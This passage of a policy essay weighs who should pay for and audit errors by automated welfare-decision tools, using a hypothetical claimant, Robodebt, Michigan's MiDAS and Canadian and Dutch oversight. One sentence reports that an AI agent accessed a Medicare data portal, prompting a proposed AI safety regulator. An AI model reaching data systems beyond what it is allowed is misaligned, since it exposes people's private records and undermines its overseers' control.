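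Officials also override correct results. Suppose they do this to 1 per cent of the tool's correct results, which is 95 cases. The total is then 495 errors, hardly better than the 500 the agency would have had without officials. The agency could double the corrections by telling officials to override more readily, which costs nothing but might also double the wrongful overrides. Or it could give them four more minutes for each file, enough to read the payslips. Over 10,000 files, that would take about 667 hours and cost about 30,000, at an assumed 45 an hour. Suppose also that the supplier charges 20,000 for the change that halves the tool's errors.

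| Arrangement | Tool errors left | Wrongful overrides | All errors | Extra cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No officials | 500 | 0 | 500 | n/a |
| Officials as now | 400 | 95 | 495 | 0 |
| Officials override twice as readily | 300 | 190 | 490 | 0 |
| Officials have four more minutes a file | 300 | 95 | 395 | 30,000 |
| Supplier halves the tool's errors | 200 | 98 | 298 | 20,000 |
| More time and a better tool | 150 | 98 | 248 | 50,000 |

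The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, meaning the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the harm when prevention costs less than the harm, and to accept it otherwise. Because the principle is about incentives rather than blame, the party held liable might have done nothing wrong.

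Changing the tool costs about 100 for each error prevented, and the change keeps working the next year. Reading the payslips would take Dray four minutes and cost 3 per file, but he couldn't know beforehand which files contained an error. He would have to check all 10,000, at a cost of 300 for each error prevented. He looks like the cheapest avoider only if one considers Pell's file alone.

It doesn't follow that the supplier should do everything. Suppose that each error causes 1,000 of harm in interest, late fees and hours spent on appeals, not counting any benefit owed to the claimant. Once the tool is better, the extra minutes prevent only 50 more errors, but they are still worth paying for because preventing each error costs 600, less than the harm it would cause. A rule that made only one party liable would allow either those 50 errors or the larger number that the tool's designer could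 have prevented.

### Four rules for who should pay

If the signing official pays, the 495 errors in 10,000 files, about a year's work for Dray at 45 files a day, would cost him 495,000. Even if only one harmed claimant in fifty sued, he would owe 9,900 a year. He can't change the three-month window. He could spend fourteen minutes on each file, but he would then finish only 32 a day and his manager would object. His easiest defence is to grant every doubtful claim, since nobody sues over money they should not have received. The German exception for intent and gross negligence keeps most of this rule's appeal, because an officer who refuses people out of spite can still lose his own money.

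The agency is a better party to hold liable, because it sets the caseload, buys the tool and chooses the score at which the screen recommends refusal. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, calls for enforceable accountability that covers suppliers' AI as well as an agency's own. Moloto (2026), in the Mail & Guardian article *The ghost in the bureaucracy*, objects to politicians who blame the software when a public system harms someone. Agency liability is also easier for Pell, who has to identify only one defendant and already knows where to find it.

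But compensation may not give the agency a reason to improve, because a wrongful refusal saves it money. Suppose that all 400 uncorrected errors are refusals of people who were each entitled to 1,500. Correct decisions would have cost the agency 600,000. If 40 people claim and each receives the missing benefit plus 1,000 for the harm, the agency pays 100,000, which is 500,000 less than if it had made no mistakes.

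A court could make the errors unprofitable by awarding each of the 40 people 15,000, but that would overpay them and leave the other 360 with nothing. It is better to require the agency, once it discovers a faulty rule, to find and pay everyone the rule affected. Paying all 400 people would cost the agency 1,000,000, so spending 20,000 on a better tool would clearly save money. The agency would need records showing whom the fault affected, and someone outside the agency would need to be able to check them.

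The third rule makes a named senior official answer for the tool. Moffett-Massey was close to this position in Michigan. Her name was on the notices and she could switch off the automatic decisions, as she eventually did. But she lacked a clear duty to act on a warning, with a consequence if she didn't. Such an official shouldn't be judged on the number of errors alone, since 248 remain in the example even after every worthwhile precaution. It would be fairer to ask whether the official tested the tool before relying on it and how long they took to respond to evidence of a fault. Pell would receive no money under this rule, so it can only supplement another one. It also fails if the job changes hands so often that each official can blame the previous one.

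Making the supplier pay part of the compensation would put pressure on the people who know most about the tool. The agency pays 20,000 for a change that might take the supplier's engineer an afternoon, say 500 of her time. If the supplier owed even a tenth of the compensation for harm caused by the tool's uncorrected errors, halving those errors would save it 20,000 a year, which would give it a reason to look for faults before anyone complained. The supplier would also raise its price to cover the risk. That is acceptable because a competitor with a more accurate tool could then charge less.

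The supplier's share has to cover wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals. If it paid only for refusals, it could protect itself by making the tool recommend more grants. The supplier should not pay for faults that came from the agency's choices, such as the score of 70. CSG had tried to prevent one such fault with its advice about the questionnaire, but the advice was ignored. The claimant should never have to depend on the supplier for payment, because a small supplier may go bankrupt before it pays anyone.

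These rules work better together. The agency should pay Pell whether or not anyone was at fault. It should then recover part of the money from the supplier if reasonable testing would have found the defect, and from Dray only for intent or gross negligence. The senior official should answer for how the agency dealt with the warnings. Pell would not have to prove who caused the error, and the parties who can find out would argue about it among themselves.

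### The objection that taxpayers pay

The main objection to agency liability is that an agency has no money of its own. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that Michigan's legislature set aside the 20 million dollars for the settlement. The state's taxpayers therefore paid, including the people MiDAS had accused. By the time the cheques went out, Moffett-Massey had been gone for seven years and the state had a different governor. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that governments don't respond to damages as firms do, because officials care more about votes than about the treasury's balance. If he is right, making the agency pay may not deter anyone.

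The evidence from Michigan doesn't settle this. Julia Dale, who ran the agency when the judge approved the settlement, said the lawsuit had shown the limitations of the old computer system, which the state had decided to replace for $78 million. But the agency had stopped the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after warnings from its own staff and long before it paid any damages. That suggests that getting evidence of errors to someone with the power to act did more to stop the decisions than the prospect of paying damages.

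Even if damages deterred nobody, compensating Pell would still be worthwhile because it spreads the loss. Twenty million dollars is about two dollars for each person in Michigan, whereas a false debt of $19,910 can ruin someone who has just lost a job.

Taking compensation out of the agency's own budget would strengthen its incentive to avoid errors, but it would be safer to take the money from the budget for software than from the budget for staff. If it came from the staff budget, the agency would employ fewer officers the next year, and Dray might have eight minutes for each file instead of ten.

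## Audits and records that show where an error began

If the agency compensates Joan Pell, it can fairly recover part of the money from the supplier or Martin Dray only if it shows what each did wrong. The refusal letter has a name and a date on it, but to find out where the error began, an auditor has to reconstruct how the tool reached its score, what Dray saw and did, and what his managers had told him to do.

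### The records behind one refusal

The auditor needs the version of the tool that scored Pell's claim, because the current version may behave differently. The auditor also needs the settings used at the time, which were a three-month average and a recommendation to refuse at 70. If the supplier had since switched to a twelve-month average, the tool would now approve Pell's claim, and the auditor would not find the error by testing it.

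The law in force on that day matters too, because a government can change the law without changing the software. Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, cites an Ombudsman's report on an Australian department that failed to keep its automated suspensions and cancellations of unemployment payments in line with changes in legislation.

The auditor also needs exact records of the income figures the tool received and the screen Dray saw, which showed the number 83 and did not mention an average. The system should log which documents Dray opened, how long he spent, whether he overrode the tool and any reason he gave.

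The last item on the list is managers' instructions, including the caseload of 45 files a day, any warning about lump sums and any message about overrides. Agencies can easily lose these instructions because managers can give them aloud. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended standards for documenting important decisions and discussions. It also wanted departments to record the assumptions behind any new compliance measure and where their data came from.

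With these records, the auditor can rerun Pell's claim, changing one thing at a time. Suppose her payslips had shown 1,200 every month and the payroll clerk had typed 2,400 for June by mistake. Correcting that figure would turn the refusal into an approval, so the error would have begun in the data. But the school did pay Pell 2,400 in June. The auditor could add the label "holiday pay, August" and rerun the claim. If the tool has no way to use the label, the average is still 1,600, and the fault is in the design.

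Other people's files provide a further check.

| Where the error began | Pell's file | Other files |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Stored income differs from the payslips | Errors cluster around one employer or data feed |
| Design fault | Stored income is right, but the tool misreads it | Similar claimants get the same wrong result, whichever officer signs |
| Unworkable caseload | Dray opened only the summary page | Colleagues also skip the payslips on full days, but read them on quiet ones |
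| Careless review | Dray opened only the summary page | Colleagues with the same caseload read the payslips |

The three-month window would leave a seasonal pattern. A cook on Pell's pay who claims in July or August has an average of 1,600, because the window includes June's double pay. In September the window also includes August, when she earned nothing, and her average falls to 1,200. The agency would therefore refuse school cooks in July and August and accept them in September, although their jobs had not changed. An individual officer's carelessness could not produce that pattern.

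Pell's file would look the same whether the caseload was unworkable or the review was careless, so the auditor has to compare how officers handle files like it, where the pay on the claim form is below the limit but the tool's average is above it. Suppose Dray opens the payslips in 10 per cent of these files. If his colleagues also open them in 10 per cent when they have 45 files a day, but in 70 per cent when they have only 30, the caseload is the likely cause. If they open them in 70 per cent even with 45 files a day, Dray looks careless, provided that his other files were no harder than theirs.

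A case can involve more than one of these faults. The engineer's window produced the wrong score, and the officer may have missed it because of the caseload. Logs are also limited evidence of attention, since an officer can leave a payslip open for four minutes without reading it. They must also be kept long enough to be useful. The six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act would just cover Pell's five-month appeal, but under Robodebt people were asked about their pay from as long as five years earlier.

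### Testing the reviewers

People can use records to explain an error after it has harmed someone. Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, wants agencies to find out beforehand whether their officials can catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight such policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty tools look safe and let agencies and suppliers shift accountability to front-line staff.

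Green proposes two stages before an agency can adopt a tool. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight would work. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve this justification.

Pell's agency would have struggled to pass the first stage. Its main evidence was that the tool matched past decisions in 94 per cent of cases, which does not measure whether an officer with ten minutes can spot a mistake in the other 6 per cent. Green's proposal would have required the agency to test the tool with officers before buying it, and a trial with a few lump-sum payslips might have revealed the problem within a week.

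The second stage is less reliable. The Dutch parliament openly passed the repayment rule that ruined families in the childcare benefits scandal, so democratic approval doesn't guarantee a decent rule. Carney doubts that governments would even allow the scrutiny. He thinks the political and financial pressures behind a large savings measure make ministers unlikely to announce it early, design it with the people affected or pilot it. His doubt is a good reason to put Green's requirement into law, since ministers in a hurry will not adopt it voluntarily.

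A tool can also pass its test and fail months later, after a minister has asked for savings and the caseload has gone up. The agency therefore needs to keep testing, which it could do with planted cases. Staff would write files for fictional claimants, put a known error in the tool's recommendation and mix the files into the ordinary queue. Airports use similar software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

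Files with planted errors have to be rare. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for particular objects missed 7 per cent of them when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An agency that planted errors in many files would make its officers more alert than usual and so overestimate how many real errors they catch.

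Suppose Dray's office has 20 officers who together decide 900 files a day, and the agency plants three wrong refusals a day for 20 working days. The officers catch 12 of the 60, a rate of 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 32 per cent. The test takes ten hours of officers' time and is precise enough to show that a manager cannot count on officers to catch most errors.

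These results reveal almost nothing about Dray. If five of the planted files reached him and he caught one, the interval for his catch rate would run from about 4 to 62 per cent, so he might be among the best officers in the building or among the worst. An agency should use the results to judge an office, and it would be unfair to discipline Dray for the four he missed.

The agency also has to plant some files in which the tool is right, or an officer who overrides everything will get a perfect score. It could then vary the caseload and the information officers receive. If officers caught 20 per cent of the errors with 45 files a day and 60 per cent with 32, the caseload would explain most of the misses. If extra time made no difference but a note about the three-month average did, the agency would learn that its officers had lacked information.

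### Australia's unfinished framework

The Ombudsman found that the aged-care assessment system did not meet two of the Robodebt recommendations, 17.1 and 17.2. Recommendation 17.1 was that the Australian government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in all its services, with rights to review, explanation and outside scrutiny. Recommendation 17.2 was that it consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

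Both recommendations asked the government only to "consider" acting, and it has been considering them for a long time. It accepted both, but the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed them as "ongoing". The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) says that a public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In an April reply to a Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) said that officials were still developing the framework. Its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a ministerial statement from July 2026, promised to develop one.

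Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) is an attempt to get the government to act sooner. Chaney, an independent, introduced it on 7 September. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let people override high-risk decisions and offer a fast review. OPAX's bill tracker entry, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no stage after that day.

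From 10 December 2026, a smaller reform will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies which kinds of decision they substantially automate and which kinds of personal information they use in them. Under a rule like this, Pell could learn that software had used her income, but not that it had averaged three months of it.

iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government has also proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal. The new regulator might not satisfy recommendation 17.2, because a regulator limited to AI might never examine a fixed-rule system like Robodebt.

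Carney, an emeritus law professor at the University of Sydney, tests the reforms by asking what would stop a new scheme that was legal but otherwise identical to Robodebt. Individual claimants would do fairly well, because a new tribunal has replaced the old one and the routes to it are largely restored. But only about 400 of the 794,000 Robodebt debts reached a tribunal. Even if the new tribunal decided every appeal correctly, most people would still depend on somebody correcting the rule itself.

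The new tribunal can refer systemic problems to ministers, departments and a revived Administrative Review Council. Carney finds this promising but untested. He is more critical of the framework consultation, which covered transparency and individual rights but neglected monitoring and enforcement. He also rejects its suggestion that agencies balance openness against protecting sensitive information about their systems. If no supplier will sell welfare software on fully transparent terms, he thinks the government should build its own, even if that costs more.

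Carney gives the example of the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which decides how much help an unemployed Australian gets. The algorithm is secret, nobody has published its error rates, and staff do not routinely override it. People cannot appeal its result to the tribunal because the law doesn't treat it as a final decision. The government announced in May 2026 that it would replace the instrument. An outside auditor with the powers in recommendation 17.2 could have demanded its error rates years ago, without waiting for a claimant to find a way to sue.

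Australia has completed many of the commission's other reforms, but btw.media points out that "implemented" means only that an agency finished an action. That isn't independent evidence that the new controls would catch another unlawful rule. Auditors could gather some of that evidence by submitting planted cases, such as a fictional debt based on averaged income, and seeing who stops them.

### Canada's directive and register

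Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, binding since 2019, requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores a system's likely effects and places it at one of four levels. The level determines which safeguards apply, and at the top two levels a person has to make the final decision.

In November 2025 the government also published a register of its AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. About 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees, so it matters how employees use them. Yet the entries rarely explained what training staff received or how they should interpret a result. Many entries for systems that classify or summarise information did not mention that these systems can make mistakes.

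The border agency's Fuzzy Search helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The register contains almost nothing about how officers review the system's flags. An auditor would first ask whether an officer who stopped a traveller had to act on the flag or could ignore it, but the traveller could not tell from the entry.

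Some systems may be missing from the register. Canadian immigration officers have used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications into simplified views, and lawyers worry that officers decide from the summary without reading the file. The immigration department says Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI, and makes no decisions. Das and colleagues could not find it in the register under that name. Dray made his error by reading only a summary page, so a register that omits summary software could miss the cause of a similar error.

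The directive's assessments are often missing too. *Bureaucratic Silences* cites a tracking project that found only 4 per cent of 303 automated government tools had an assessment the public could read.

The visa triage system, which is separate from Chinook, does have a published assessment. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares that assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The system sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and can automatically find an applicant eligible. Only officers can refuse an application, and the department does not tell them the system's rules or show them its analysis.

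This arrangement makes blame easier to assign than in Pell's case. An officer who never sees a score cannot defer to it, so a careless refusal is more clearly the officer's own. But an officer who notices that an application was not automatically approved could guess that the system detected something complicated in it, and read the file more suspiciously. The department could test this by withholding automatic approval from a random sample of applications that qualified for it, sending them to officers, and counting how many the officers refused.

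The assessment reports audit trails, change logs and override logs, much the same records an auditor would want for Pell. Many of the supporting materials are not public. Only nine of the 65 questions about risk call for a long written answer. The department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system only approves.

On Reddit, applicants tried to work out from one another's cases why officers had refused them. One wrote that an officer refused a friend a transit visa because his finances were "insufficient", though he had 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover in Canada. Posts like this show that a well-documented system can leave an applicant with no usable explanation. They don't show whether the triage system played any part, and people who were refused have more reason to post than people who got visas. An auditor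 with access to the logs might find the reason for the friend's refusal in minutes, but the friend has no way to request such a check.

### The Dutch Court of Audit

Canada's register and assessments rely on agencies' own reports, whereas the Netherlands Court of Audit is independent of the government and examines the systems directly. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the court checked nine algorithms, some simple and some complex, against a common list of requirements covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, unauthorised access and poor control over performance.

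The court chose the nine algorithms itself, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are defective. An algorithm can also fail a requirement without having harmed anyone. An agency with no record of changes to its software may have made every decision correctly, but it would have trouble proving this to a claimant who disagreed.

The court followed up with a broader survey, *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), in which 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems. Only 5 per cent were in the public algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Because the survey relied on self-reporting, it is weaker evidence about any single system than the 2022 audit, but it shows that an auditor who started from the register would miss most of the reported systems.

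### Whether logging makes officials follow the tool

Lipsky described how workers change their behaviour to suit what their supervisors can count, and a detailed log gives supervisors much more to count. If Dray has to justify only his overrides, the log will contain a paragraph to criticise whenever he disagrees with the tool, but only a click whenever he agrees. A cautious officer will notice that nobody questions the clicks. Das and colleagues make the related point that recommendations in Canada's systems can steer staff towards preferred options, particularly where these fit performance measures.

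The logs may also concentrate blame on the officials whose work they record in most detail. Dray signs about 10,000 decisions a year, and each leaves a timed record. The minister's savings target may appear in only one letter, and there may be no record of the meeting at which the purchasing team chose a score of 70. An inquiry that follows the documents will find many examples of Dray's haste before it finds the reason for it. He would then be in a moral crumple zone even if everyone on the inquiry were trying to be fair.

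The agency can remove part of the incentive by treating agreement and disagreement with the tool alike. If Dray overrides the tool three times a day, the system could also prompt him to explain three randomly chosen decisions in which he followed it. It would then be clear that "The score was 83" is a weak explanation. Writing these explanations takes time, so the agency would have to reduce his caseload.

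Who can read the log also matters. Auditors outside Dray's chain of command could see individual records, while his manager would see only office totals. As a precedent, American pilots have been able since the 1970s to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. Dray would have more reason to admit that he had stopped reading payslips if the admission led to a smaller caseload rather than a disciplinary hearing.

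Managers need their own log, which should record who set the caseload, who chose the threshold, and when each warning from staff arrived and received a reply. It would have protected Colleen Taylor, who warned her superiors about Robodebt, and exposed the people who ignored her. Officials should also be able to see their own records and add to them. Dray might find it uncomfortable to write "Ten minutes, payslips not read", but that note would be Dray's best evidence later.

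These protections can hide misconduct if they are too strict. If Dray skipped payslips only for claimants with foreign surnames, individual records might be the only way to find out, and the agency would need to act on them. A rule that kept such records from everyone would also have protected the Boston clerks who lost applicants' files. The auditors should be able to pass on a named officer's records when they find evidence of discrimination, deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, and the officer should have a chance to answer before anyone decides on a penalty.
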